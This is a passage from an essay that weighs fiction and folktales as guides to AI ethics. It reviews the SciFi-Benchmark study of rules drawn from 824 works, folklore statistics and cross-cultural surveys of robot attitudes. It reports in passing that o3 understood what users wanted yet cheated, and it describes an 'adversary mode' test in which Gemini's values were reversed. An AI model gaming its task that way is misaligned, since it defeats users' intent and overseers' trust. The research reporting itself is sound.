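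Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that if only people can be responsible, then using robots replaces responsible agents with machines that are not. This is a serious problem for the principles. A register might identify the manager who answers for a hospital's robots, but that manager isn't at the bedside, as a nurse would be, to notice that a patient is frightened. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, complains more broadly that the principles failed to last because the group started without an adequate understanding of what it means to be human. That seems too harsh about their influence, since a 2016 British Standard on robot ethics incorporated them. Bryson also sees essentially the same principles in those agreed by the OECD and the G20 countries in 2019, though she co-wrote the EPSRC principles and so is not a neutral judge.

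Asimov contributed a short, famous list that experts could correct. Bryson recalls that the organisers gave the group little guidance and didn't ask for a document, so having a familiar list to disagree with probably helped.

### Generating rules from 824 works

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), of Google DeepMind and Princeton, tried to use fiction on a much larger scale. They wanted a test of whether an AI system makes decisions people approve of. They also wanted sets of rules, which they call constitutions, to include in the instructions of a language model that controls a robot.

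Researchers asked Google's language model Gemini to list works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, and got 824 films, television programmes, novels and scientific books. For each work, Gemini listed the moments of decision. It then described each situation and what the machine did, and invented good and bad alternatives. In the film *WALL-E*, for example, a robot that compacts rubbish on a deserted Earth finds a green shoot, and could look after the plant, study it or crush it. The process produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers.

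For each work, Gemini then wrote short rules that would prevent the bad choices and allow the good ones, over 13,000 in total. The researchers put some sets of rules together at random and built others by "auto-merging." In auto-merging, Gemini checks one new rule at a time and discards it if it has ethical problems. If the rule overlaps with one already in the set, Gemini keeps the more important of the two. Otherwise, it adds the new rule. Gemini then ranks the rules by importance. Because it compares rules only in pairs, it can miss conflicts among three or more.

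In auto-amending, Gemini lists a rule's ethical problems, rewrites the rule to address them, and repeats this up to ten times. One rule from Čapek's *R.U.R.* barred the robot from starting violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense". The researchers say rules from fiction can be biased towards conflict because the plots are. By the fifth amendment, Gemini had ruled out self-defence that might harm a person. Asimov had put human safety above a robot's survival in 1942, and the British group had removed robots' right to self-defence in 2010.

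To test the rules, the researchers used 51 questions with 264 answers, all from six works: *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Three people judged whether each answer was desirable. The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The researchers also ran the test in an "adversary mode", in which they told Gemini to swap its ideas of good and bad. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024:

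| What the researchers scored | Agreement with people | Agreement in adversary mode |
|---|---|---|
| The fictional machines' own choices | 21.2% | not applicable |
| Gemini with no rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 32 random rules from the 824 works | 94.2% | 78.3% |
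| Gemini with 128 merged rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

### What the percentages measure

The 95.8% that Sermanet and colleagues present as a result of taking rules from science fiction is the score for Asimov's own laws after Gemini amended them. The best score in the table for rules drawn from the 824 works is 94.2%. A single sentence about doing what is best for humanity scores 91.0%, so using the plots added about six answers out of 189. Part of that gain may be luck, because the researchers tried 182 sets of rules on the same questions, and the highest of that many scores usually overstates how good the rules are.

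Part of the rise from 79.4% probably also comes from a change in the question. Without rules, Gemini was asked whether an answer was desirable, but with rules it was asked whether the answer violated them. The researchers describe the second question as usually more straightforward.

The 21.2% for fictional machines mostly reflects what makes a plot work. In *2001*, for example, much of the story depends on the ship's computer, HAL, refusing to let an astronaut back in. If each of the 51 questions contributes at most one choice by a fictional machine, 21.2% can only mean 7 out of 33.

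Comparing this figure with Gemini's is also misleading, because fictional machines are scored on what they did and Gemini on how it marked a list of possible answers. As METR found with o3, a model can identify what a user wants and still not do it. Sermanet and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a generally intelligent machine is unlikely to turn the world into paperclips through misunderstanding its instructions, because Gemini identified what people would want. This is close to Pinker's objection to the Midas story, and o3's behavior is as much of a problem for their argument as for his.

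The researchers acknowledge that leaving out the answers on which people disagreed made the test easier. Some of the remaining questions have obvious answers, such as whether people approve of a nuclear strike on large cities. The researchers also accept that three judges are too few, though they expect people everywhere to agree about such extreme cases. Leaving out the disputed answers may be why the Three Laws score so well, even though Asimov spent decades finding ways to break them. He looked for situations in which a reasonable rule gives a bad or doubtful result, and reasonable judges are likely to disagree about some of those.

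### Plots from memory

For this project, Gemini relied on its training instead of reading or watching the 824 works, and it got some of them wrong. In *The Terminator*, the military network Skynet attacks humanity because it sees people as a threat to itself, but in Gemini's version it reasons that a nuclear strike is the logical way to preserve the planet.

The researchers reply that a benchmark doesn't need to match the original scripts, because a changed scene can involve an equally difficult decision. They are right about the test questions, since a rule that fails in a given situation fails whether Asimov or Gemini thought of the situation. But accuracy does matter for claims about fiction, such as the 21.2%, and for that figure the researchers removed some choices by hand when they didn't match the script. Accuracy also matters for their finding that misinterpreted instructions are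 the most common reason for a machine's bad decision, at 14.8% of 13,058 moments, since Gemini supplied both the moments and the reasons. Changing a character's motive can also change the rule drawn from the story. Skynet's motive in the film suggests that a machine shouldn't put its own survival above people's lives, while the motive Gemini gave it suggests that a machine shouldn't kill people for the sake of the planet.

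The list of works also includes 95 scientific books about the challenges of real AI and robots, and some of the most practical rules may have come from those. Gemini's own judgement must also have shaped the rules a good deal. While building one set of 128 rules, it rejected 579 candidates for ethical problems, over a quarter of those it considered. To find out what the stories add, the researchers could ask Gemini to write the same number of rules without mentioning any stories, and then test both sets.

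Long sets of rules have an advantage in adversary mode, where the 128 amended rules reach 92.3%. The researchers suggest that a specific rule, such as not leaving a fenced area, works even for a model with its values reversed, because the model can follow it without any idea of what is good. That is a reason to write detailed rules, but not to take them from novels. The amended set is also over 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, which makes it slow for a robot to use and hard for a person to check.

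Rules from the 824 works were also among the best on another test, the ASIMOV Benchmark, which is based mostly on photographs of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. This is the best evidence that the rules are useful outside fiction. Still, Sermanet and colleagues offer the rules for research only and want experts to review any such rules before a robot uses them. They warn that writers need plots people will pay for, which may draw attention away from the ordinary accidents that real robots could cause. Hospital reports cover those accidents better, but they can't include injuries from kinds of robot that nobody has built yet.

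## Folktale catalogues: what it shows that many peoples tell similar stories

A single story about a powerful servant may reflect only one author's odd idea, but hundreds of such stories are harder to dismiss. Norwegians tell of a mill that won't stop grinding, Greeks told of a pestle that wouldn't stop carrying water, and the *Arabian Nights* has a genie who wants to kill the man who frees him. Readers may be tempted to conclude that these stories record something true about powerful helpers, on the grounds that so many peoples can't all have made the same mistake.

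This kind of argument sometimes works. If ten tribes that had never met all said that a certain berry was poisonous, a traveller should avoid it, because the most likely explanation is that people in each tribe ate it and fell ill. But this works only if the tribes agree, reached their opinions separately, and had some experience of the berry. The argument about helpers must meet the same three conditions, and folklorists have spent more than a century collecting material that helps to check them.

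### The mill that grinds salt

Folklorists compare stories by tale type and by motif. A tale type is a recurring plot. The standard catalogue of types is called the ATU index after Antti Aarne, who published the first version in 1910, Stith Thompson, who expanded it twice, and Hans-Jörg Uther, who rewrote it in 2004. It gives each type a number, a title and a plot summary. Uther (2024), in *Introduction to the Revised and Supplemented Edition*, explains that he includes a type only if collectors have found it among at least three ethnic groups or over a long period. A motif is a smaller element, such as a woman using a magic gift to change her situation. Uther admits that the boundary between types and motifs is not distinct.

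The magic mill is type 565. *Why the Sea Is Salty* (Ashliman, 2008) collects versions from Iceland, Norway, Denmark and Germany. In the Norwegian one, a poor man trades a side of bacon to the devils in hell for a hand mill, and an old man outside teaches him how to use it. It grinds him a Christmas dinner and, later, enough gold to cover his house. His rich brother buys it without learning how to stop it, nearly drowns in herrings and broth, and pays to have it taken back. A ship's captain buys it next and hurries away before the owner can change his mind. He asks it for salt, can't stop it, and goes down with his ship. The mill is still grinding on the seabed, which is why the sea is salty.

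The captain could illustrate Wiener's fear of a machine that nobody can stop, though the tellers disagree about what goes wrong. In the Danish version, sailors spy on the mill's young owner, then throw him overboard and steal the mill without having learned the exact command that stops it. The German captain beats a boy until he gives up the words that start the mill, but doesn't think to ask for the words that stop it. In an Irish version, which *How the Sea Became Salty* summarises, the poor brother lends the mill and forgets to mention the stopping words. Depending on the version, the tale could be a warning about theft, cruelty, haste or a careless handover.

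In the Icelandic version, King Frodi's millstones are so heavy that only two enslaved women of enormous strength can turn them. They grind gold, peace and happiness for him, but he lets them rest no longer than a cuckoo stays silent, so they grind out an army against him and he dies that night. The sea king who takes the mill orders them to grind salt. At midnight they ask whether he has had enough, he tells them to continue, and his ship sinks. The women understand their orders, and the trouble doesn't come from a missing command. Frodi's part is closer to the revolt in *R.U.R.* than to Midas, although the story shares a catalogue number with the Danish coffee mill. Uther warns that the description of a type can show a tale's structure but not its meanings, so a long list of versions under one number doesn't show that the tellers agreed about anything.

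### Where the similarities come from

Two peoples may tell the same story because they inherited it from common ancestors. When a people splits up, each group keeps telling the tale but changes it. *The Phylogeny of Little Red Riding Hood* compares this to biological descent, since a folktale gains some parts and loses others as it passes from one generation to the next.

They may also have borrowed it, from traders, conquerors or books. Until the 1960s, according to Uther, folklorists generally believed that oral traditions had survived unchanged for centuries, but many supposedly oral tales turned out to have a long history in print. One detail in the German mill tale suggests borrowing. The captain chops the mill to pieces with his sword, and every piece becomes a little mill that grinds salt. In Lucian's satire, Eucrates chops his pestle in two and gets two water carriers. Any people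 might imagine a servant that won't stop, but two storytellers are unlikely to have separately invented the multiplying pieces, like the birds in the flood stories. If the detail was borrowed, the mill and the pestle are not two independent warnings.

Or the two peoples may tell similar stories because their minds are similar. The anthropologist Manvir Singh, who is building a global database of myths and folktales, discussed this in *Why are stories important for society?*, an episode of the podcast Crossing Channels. He thinks people who are suffering or uncertain tend to look for a cause, and to accept stories that blame an agent, such as a witch or an angry ancestor. People with this tendency would tell stories about spiteful servants whether or not real servants behaved that way.

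Finally, peoples may tell similar stories because they live in similar conditions. People who live beside a salt sea wonder why it is salty, but they don't all explain it with a mill. Ashliman includes a tale from the Philippines in which a giant builds a palace of white salt bricks for the goddess of the dark. Millions of men carry the bricks across bridges until Ocean, who can't sleep, destroys the bridges with her waves, and the salt dissolves. Apart from explaining why the sea is salty, this tale has almost nothing in common with the mill tale.

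When tellers know their surroundings, some of that knowledge gets into their tales. For example, *Biogeographical distributions of trickster animals* links the places where people tell of a trickster hare to the places where real hares live. Someone who had read only the stories could reasonably guess where to find hares. Tellers of the mill tale similarly knew about masters, servants, floods and shipwrecks, but they had never seen an intelligent machine, so the argument can't rely on the kind of experience that made the tribes worth believing about the berry.

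### Forty versions from three originals

In November 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton, who was chairing the meeting, asked how many of the societies were independent, since some might have copied a custom from the same source. Researchers still call this Galton's problem.

Shared descent can greatly weaken an argument from stories. A collector might have forty recorded versions of a tale about a dangerous helper, each of which, taken alone, would have a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for the claim that powerful machines are dangerous. If the versions were independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 45, raising a belief held at 10% to about 83%. If all forty descended from three originals, and the retellings added no evidence, they would multiply the odds by only 1.33, raising the belief to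 about 13%.

The second figure is much closer to the truth, but it may be slightly too low. Tellers in all forty communities could have dropped the tale or given it a happier ending, so keeping the sinking ship was a choice of some kind. That choice is decent evidence that audiences enjoy stories in which a greedy captain drowns. It would be evidence about powerful helpers only if tellers tended to keep the tales that matched their experience and forget the others, and a collector would have to show that they did.

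### The age of Indo-European tales

Graça da Silva and Tehrani (2016), in *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales*, tried to distinguish inherited tales from borrowed ones. They took the 275 "tales of magic" in Uther's catalogue, which include the mill, and recorded which of them appear in each of 50 populations that speak Indo-European languages. They used the family tree of the languages to stand in for that of the peoples. An inherited tale should cluster among peoples whose languages are closely related, while a borrowed one should cluster among peoples who live near each other.

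For 100 of the 275 tales, the clustering on the tree was stronger than chance would easily explain, although about 14 would pass a test this strict by luck. Graça da Silva and Tehrani then compared each population with its linguistic relatives and with its neighbours within 1,000 kilometres. Inheritance mattered more than borrowing for 76 tales. In 56 cases, neighbours were less likely to share a tale, which may mean that people tended to reject their neighbours' stories.

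Next, they worked back along the tree to estimate which tales the ancestors of these peoples told. Writers first recorded "Beauty and the Beast" and "Rumpelstiltskin" in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but both seem to date from when the main western branches of the language family were forming, between 2,500 and 6,000 years ago. Only "The Smith and the Devil" had good support at the root of the tree, which represents the speakers of the language from which all the others descend. The estimated probability that these speakers told it was 87%.

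In this tale, a blacksmith promises his soul to the devil or another evil being in return for the power to weld any materials together. He then uses this power to stick the devil to a tree and gets out of the bargain. So the oldest tale the study could find is about a deal for superhuman power in which the human wins. That is a good reason not to give a warning more authority because it is old, since by the same reasoning this tale should reassure us about AI.

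The study is evidence about the people who told the tales. Graça da Silva and Tehrani infer that the early speakers worked metal, since a story about a smith makes little sense to people who have never met one. This fits the theory that they were Bronze Age herders from the grasslands north of the Black Sea. The inheritance result also weakens the argument about helpers, because the stronger the case that fifty peoples inherited a tale from the same ancestors, the closer their versions come to being a single observation.

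The percentages make the dating look more secure than it is. The root of the language tree is uncertain, with a probability of 77%. An earlier study of "The Kind and the Unkind Girls" found that the tale's European versions varied with geography, not language. Graça da Silva and Tehrani accept that borrowing probably mattered much more for tales that failed their first test, including this one.

The catalogue also causes problems because Uther uses only printed sources and says that it covers large regions such as India poorly. A tale that was told in India but never printed there will seem to be missing from India, and so may seem younger than it is. D'Huy, Le Quellec and colleagues (2017) complained in *Studying folktale diffusion needs unbiased dataset*, a letter about a different study that relied on the catalogue, that non-European traditions are severely under-represented. Uther, who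 also signed the letter, lists 8 African versions of type 313, "The Magic Flight", while the Russian folklorist Yuri Berezkin lists 27 in his own catalogue. The missing African tales matter a great deal for any claim that the whole world tells a story, but less for a study of Indo-European peoples.

### Folklore and attitudes in a thousand societies

In *Folklore* (2021), the economists Michalopoulos and Xue used Berezkin's catalogue of motifs from roughly a thousand societies. They first checked that the motifs matched what was already known about each group's surroundings and way of life. Then they used machine learning and human readers to classify the motifs by subject, and compared the results with how people live and think.

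Where tales show men as naturally dominant, women tend to have lower status today. Groups whose tales show tricksters coming to a bad end tend to be more trusting and more prosperous. People are more willing to take risks if characters in their traditional stories are rewarded for taking on a challenge. Michalopoulos and Xue found similar patterns among the children of immigrants, which makes it less likely that a country's present laws or economy fully explain them.

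Galton's problem applies to societies as well as to stories, because neighbouring peoples may share tales, attitudes and trade routes without any of these causing the others. *Neighbours and relatives* re-examines published correlations between culture and environment and finds that similarity between neighbours can often explain them. Researchers try to correct for this, but *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process* reports simulations in which the usual corrections still left too many false positives. These criticisms are general, so they don't refute the folklore results, but they are a reason to treat those results cautiously.

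In the World Bank's *On folklore and ‘Folklore’ (QJE, forthcoming)*, the social scientist Michael Woolcock welcomes the study but calls this way of assessing folklore "a mile wide and an inch deep". He quotes its finding that tales of a hero overcoming challenges are twice as common among the Dutch as among Russians, and asks how old stories could affect incomes now, and under what conditions. Economic life could also shape the stories, since merchants who depend on trust may come to prefer tales in which cheats suffer. Woolcock also asks what the tales mean to the people who live by them, which a table of motifs can't show. The Icelandic and Danish mills are a small example of what such a table leaves out.

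If the results hold up, they support the second of the five claims about *R.U.R.*, the one about the people who tell a story. A researcher could use the same method to test whether peoples with many tales of treacherous helpers are slower to trust servants, officials or new technology. A positive result would describe those peoples' attitudes, but it wouldn't show whether their distrust of a particular machine was justified, since that would depend on the machine.

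### Larson's talking objects

In *Talking to Extraordinary Objects*, Martha Larson (2026) argues that designers rely too much on making technology seem human. Folktales offer an alternative because they are full of objects that people talk to without treating them as people. When Jack runs off with the ogre's golden harp, it shouts for its master, but readers think Jack is stealing the harp, not kidnapping it.

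She sorts such objects by how they use language and by how much they grasp of what people intend. These are some of her examples:

| Object | Use of language | What it grasps |
|---|---|---|
| The cave in "Ali Baba" | Responds to one fixed command | Nothing about the speaker, so it opens for anyone |
| The stick in "The Ass, the Table, and the Stick" | Responds to one fixed command | Which enemy its owner wants it to hit |
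| The ring in "Soria Moria Castle" | Responds to ordinary speech | Not its owner's intent, so it grants a wish he didn't mean |
| The ogre's harp | Responds and calls out | Who its owner is |
| A grinding stone in a West African tale | Speaks | That a greedy spider shouldn't take it |
| The mirror in "Snow White" | Answers questions | Nothing that stops it feeding the queen's jealousy |

The most useful comparison is between the ring, which copes with far more language, and the stick, which is better at doing what its owner wants. Someone using a fluent AI assistant could remember this pair and check that the assistant has understood a request before relying on it. The tales are good enough for this purpose because one coherent example shows that fluency differs from a grasp of intent. Finding out how much the two differ in a real system requires tests.

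Larson's scheme has no obvious place for the behaviour METR found in o3, which could report what its users wanted and cheated anyway. In her examples, an object that understands its owner's intent acts on it. Frodi's enslaved women know what he wants and act against it, but they are people with a grievance.

Larson says that folktales are likely to help designers through "inspiration on the basis of key examples" rather than statistics, because a tale exists in a more abstract form than any of its recorded texts, and many tales may be lost. This limit is sensible, and it means Galton's problem doesn't affect her main argument, since a designer can get a good idea from the stick without knowing whether the Germans borrowed it.

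Larson goes further when she calls folktales "representative of the collective imagination of humankind", just after citing Graça da Silva and Tehrani on how old some of them are. But their study covered only speakers of Indo-European languages, and most of her own examples are European. She also draws a warning from the salt mill, which had no human-like motives and still changed the whole ocean. The tale illustrates how an object could do enormous harm without any intent to, but an engineer who doubted that AI could do so could reasonably ask for a better example, since the mill is magic.

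### Helpers that serve well

Anyone looking for tales in which magic goes wrong will find plenty, as will anyone looking for the opposite. Uther's catalogue has a division for supernatural helpers, and many of them are excellent. Cinderella's gets her to the ball, and Puss in Boots turns a miller's son into a nobleman. Ashliman's *Folklore and Mythology* (1996) gathers versions of type 500, in which the hero or heroine defeats a threatening helper by discovering his name. Even Rumpelstiltskin, one such helper, spins the straw into gold as he promised, and the danger lies in what he demands in return.

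The mill also serves its first owner well. In the Norwegian version it makes him rich and never harms him. In the Danish version it grinds bread and butter for Hans and stops when he tells it to. Readers could call type 565 a tale about a reliable tool or a disastrous one, depending on whether they follow Hans or the sailors. In most of these versions the mill ruins someone who stole it or who wanted it too much to ask for instructions, so the tellers seem to have been more interested in greed than in the mill.

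Scholars can also select stories one-sidedly. *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* compares the stories of the Agta of the Philippines with those of other hunter-gatherers. The researchers explain that an unbiased sample is hard to get because ethnographers record different kinds of story, and that they deliberately chose stories about norms of social behaviour. Readers can allow for this selection because the researchers disclose it. People who cite three or four wish tales in an argument about AI almost never say how many others they passed over.

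A fairer test would start with a random sample of tale types that involve a powerful helper or a magic object, drawn from both Berezkin's and Uther's catalogues. Readers who didn't know the study's purpose would record who gets hurt in each tale, and whether the cause is a badly worded order, the helper's malice or a theft. The researchers would group versions that share an origin. They would also need a comparison sample of tales with neither a helper nor a magic object, since greedy characters in folktales usually come to harm even without magic. If harm were more common in the first sample, that would suggest that people in many places worried about handing work to something stronger than themselves. They may have had good reasons to worry, based on their experience with servants, soldiers and oxen. An engineer applying those reasons to a machine would still have to find the causal connection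 that Bartha asks for.

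## Japan's friendly robots and comparison between cultures

Arguments about AI that compare cultures usually start with Japan. A common claim is that Japanese people welcome robots because Buddhism and Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, taught them that objects can have spirits, and because they grew up with Astro Boy, a kind and powerful robot child that the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka created in the early 1950s. Westerners supposedly fear robots because the Bible sets human beings above the rest of nature and because they grew up with *Frankenstein*.

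In *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, Ito (2018), then director of the MIT Media Lab, attributes the difference to religion and the history of slavery. He writes that in Shinto, humans are not particularly special, and spirits live in everything, including rocks and tools. He quotes Tezuka, who said that robots met "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance" in Japan. He also wonders whether Westerners fear a robot revolt because slave owners feared a slave revolt.

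The claim connects a tradition to stories, and those stories to attitudes. Ito then adds the moral conclusion that people should respect robots along with everything else. Each of these steps needs a different kind of evidence.

To show that Shinto shaped the stories, a historian would have to find storytellers drawing on it and rule out other sources. Tezuka's remark helps, but he also loved Walt Disney's films, and his plot has a lot in common with that of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. A scientist builds Astro Boy to replace his dead son, loses patience when the robot doesn't grow, and sells him to a circus.

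To show that the stories shaped attitudes, a researcher would have to compare similar people who had and hadn't seen them, or run experiments like those psychologists have run on films. People's memories of what influenced them are not enough, because they can be wrong. Ito, for example, says he grew up watching *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, but it first aired in 1995, when he was 29.

A survey can show that people like robots but not what people owe robots, so a moral conclusion needs an argument. Researchers also have to check whether Japanese and Western attitudes differ before they explain why.

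### Early surveys about robots

Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, surveyed 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. Most were students. The Japanese worried significantly more than the others about robots' effect on society, although the researchers had expected them to be especially positive.

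Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave the same questionnaire to 467 people from seven countries. About half came from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The questionnaire measures negative attitudes toward interacting with robots, robots' influence on society, and robots with emotions, each on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores more negative.

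| Country (number of people) | Interacting | Society | Emotions | Share from Aibo communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (59) | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 | 63% |
| United Kingdom (58) | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 | 50% |
| Japan (135) | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 | 60% |
| Netherlands (41) | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 | 32% |
| Germany (109) | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 | 38% |
| China (44) | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 | 55% |
| Mexico (21) | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 | 24% |

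The Japanese were less negative than the Germans about interacting with robots and about robots' influence on society, which fits the common claim. But they had the highest score of all for unease about robots with emotions, which is unexpected if they believe that everything has a spirit. The Americans had the lowest scores on the other two scales, although they should be afraid of robots if *Frankenstein* and the Bible make people afraid.

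Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the Japanese are not as positive about robots as the stereotype suggests. They don't show that the Japanese are more negative than Americans, because the differences between those two countries could all be due to chance. Countries are also hard to rank because their samples included different shares of Aibo fans, who were less negative about robots than other respondents. Aibo fans made up over 60% of the Americans but only 24% of the Mexicans (last column of the table), which probably explains some of the gap between the United States and Mexico.

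These studies are nearly twenty years old, and most of their participants had never talked to a machine that could hold a conversation. But at least one later study had the same result. In *Cultural Variations in Human-Agent Interaction*, a 2024 thesis from Vienna, Kanya set out to challenge the belief that the Japanese accept robots more readily than other people do, and found no support for that belief.

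### What people thought of AI in 2025

Larger polls now ask about AI instead of robots. For the Pew Research Center, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report surveys of more than 33,000 adults in 25 countries. The interviewers asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. These are some of the results:

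| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |

The common claim fits the figures for Japan and the United States, but not those for several other countries. The German figures are almost the same as the Japanese ones, and Germany has neither Shinto nor Astro Boy to explain them. Israelis are the most excited of the 25 peoples, although the idea that humans rule over nature comes from the Hebrew Bible. South Koreans are much less concerned than the Japanese, although Shinto never took root in South Korea. In Japan, 16% of people are mainly excited, which is the median for the 25 countries.

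Ito's explanation by slavery is no better supported. Brazil imported more enslaved Africans than any other country and ranks near the top for concern, as he would expect, but so does Italy, which had no plantations.

Differences within a country can be larger than those between countries. In Greece, the Pew Research Center found that 59% of people aged 50 and over are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. This 41-point gap is nearly twice the gap between the United States and Japan, and both generations of Greeks inherited the same religion and myths.

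Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports a 2025 poll of over 30 countries in which Japanese people were consistently among the least likely to agree with eight statements about AI. Some statements expressed excitement and others nervousness, so the Japanese may have felt less strongly about AI than other people did, or they may have been reluctant to commit themselves. Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson found in 1995 that Japanese and Chinese students chose the middle of a rating scale more often than North American students did. Such a habit would also raise Pew's figure for Japanese people who are equally concerned and excited.

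How Indonesia compares with Japan depends on the poll. Stanford HAI places Indonesia among the most optimistic countries about AI, but in Pew's survey Indonesians were slightly less excited and slightly more concerned than the Japanese. A writer could therefore cite Indonesia as an Asian country that is either more or less enthusiastic than Japan.

Even a clear ranking would not show that religion caused it. Japan and the United States also differ in the age of their populations, their health care systems and how easily companies can dismiss workers. Adding more countries helps less than it seems to, because Galton's problem applies here too. China, Korea and Japan took much of their Buddhism and Confucianism from one another, so they are not independent cases.

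### How Japan got its reputation

If the attitudes are this ordinary, the reputation needs another explanation. In *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, Šabanović (2014) attributes the reputation to the work of Japan's government, companies and engineers. She spent four months in a Japanese robotics laboratory in 2005 and interviewed researchers in sixteen others.

That year more than 22 million people visited a world fair in Aichi, the centre of the Japanese car industry. About a hundred robots at the fair cleaned, gave directions and looked after children. The economics ministry wanted "partner robots" to become a major industry, so it had a reason to make visitors comfortable with them. Mechanical dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867) stood at the entrance to the robot pavilion, and the organisers presented them as the ancestors of modern robots.

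Šabanović calls this an invented tradition, the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term for a recent practice that people present as an old one. The dolls had fallen into obscurity, and people revived them in the 1960s to answer the charge that Japan's technology came from elsewhere. Popular pictures from the 1930s also don't fit the story, because they showed threatening robots arriving from abroad. People similarly project the golem's modern role back onto earlier centuries, but only the Japanese version had the support of a government ministry.

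The engineers contributed too. PARO, a robot seal for people in nursing homes, comes with a birth certificate that names the town of Nanto as its birthplace, although its designer also worked on it in Tsukuba, Massachusetts and Zurich. One professor told Šabanović that his compatriots treat everything as if it had a soul, and linked this to the side of the brain they use to hear natural sounds. Others said that robots could fill jobs that Japan would otherwise have to give to immigrants. Šabanović thinks such talk hides conservative politics behind advanced technology.

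The American anthropologist Jennifer Robertson makes a similar argument in her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*. She examined a plan by Shinzo Abe's government for robots to make up for an ageing population and a shortage of workers. According to The Japan Society's review, she found similarities to right-wing wartime propaganda and described the plan as "advanced technology in the service of traditionalism".

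However, Robertson accepts much of the common claim. In *Robot Companions*, Gygi quotes an article in which she writes that robots are "living things within the Shinto universe". He objects that very little is known about early Shinto, and that the picture of it as a gentle religion of nature comes largely from Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s, 80s and 90s. He thinks scholars who explain robots by an ancient belief in spirits are repeating the government's branding.

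His best example is a robot priest at a cemetery in Yokohama. Two anthropologists cited it as evidence for the Shinto view of the world. They took the example from an earlier scholar, who took it from a 1993 magazine article titled "Buddhist Monk Machine". When a journalist visited the robot, the people behind it told him that it never forgot an anniversary and that the service was free.

Gygi doesn't deny that objects in Japan can seem alive. Priests hold ceremonies to bring the Buddha's presence into a statue, for instance. But worshippers don't expect the statue to move. In a story set in 1082, a statue of the Buddha Amida steps down from its altar, walks ahead of the priest Eikan and looks back to tell him he is slow. Eikan is so astonished that he stops walking. The story would have no point if its audience expected statues to move.

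The criticism weakens the common claim but doesn't refute it. A government can promote an image that is partly true, and officials may have chosen Shinto because it already meant something to people. But the image itself is no longer evidence for the claim, since friendly robots are about as likely to appear on Japanese television if a ministry wants the public to love robots as if the public already does. *Staging the Robot*, which draws on 14 months in Japanese and British laboratories in 2022 and 2023, suggests that the promotion continues. It describes how the Japanese state, industry, media and universities present care robots as reliable and often overlook the views of the people who would use them.

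### Stories from more than two cultures

Comparing "Japan" with "the West" also treats each as having one kind of story. *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, covers many more places. Anton Pervushin writes about the evil robots and the funny robots of Soviet science fiction. Eleonora Lima discusses *Ranxerox*, an Italian comic about a violent android that radical students build from photocopier parts. In a chapter on Singapore, Cheryl Julia Lee and Graham Matthews describe stories in which AI is less a humanoid than part of a city's infrastructure. Jason Edward Lewis asks what AI would be like if Indigenous peoples designed it according to their own ideas of kinship.

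Bing Song argues in the collection that Chinese thinkers may have been less alarmed by AI because Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism never gave human beings the supreme place in the world. But one of the oldest Chinese stories about an artificial man, in the Daoist book *Liezi*, isn't calm. A craftsman called Yan Shi shows King Mu a figure that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king is ready to execute Yan Shi, until the craftsman takes the figure apart and shows that it is only leather, wood and glue.

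Cave and Dihal's contributors are specialists who each chose their own material, so nobody could use the chapters to rank countries by their fear of machines. The collection is better suited to refuting generalisations. For example, Soviet children laughed at robots without a Shinto tradition, so Shinto isn't necessary for a culture to treat robots lightly.

### An ethics for AI from ubuntu

Some writers compare cultures to work out how people should design or treat AI. Ito draws on Shinto, and the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom draws on Buddhism in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020). Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher who works in South Africa, makes an unusually clear argument of this kind in "African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility" (2021).

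Metz draws on ideas common in sub-Saharan Africa, including ubuntu. The word means something like "humanness" in Zulu, Xhosa and related languages, and people often explain it with the proverb that a person is a person through other persons. His target is utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total benefit. He gives four reasons why machines should not follow it, which concern human dignity, the rights of groups, duties to family, and self-sacrifice. The argument about family needs these steps:

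1. A machine that maximises utility gives equal weight to a benefit whoever receives it.
2. Living well consists largely in sharing a life with other people and caring for them, and for most people these ties are strongest within the family.
3. People therefore owe more to their relatives than to strangers, even when a stranger would benefit slightly more.
4. A machine that acts for people should respect the duties they have.
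5. So engineers should not build it to maximise utility.

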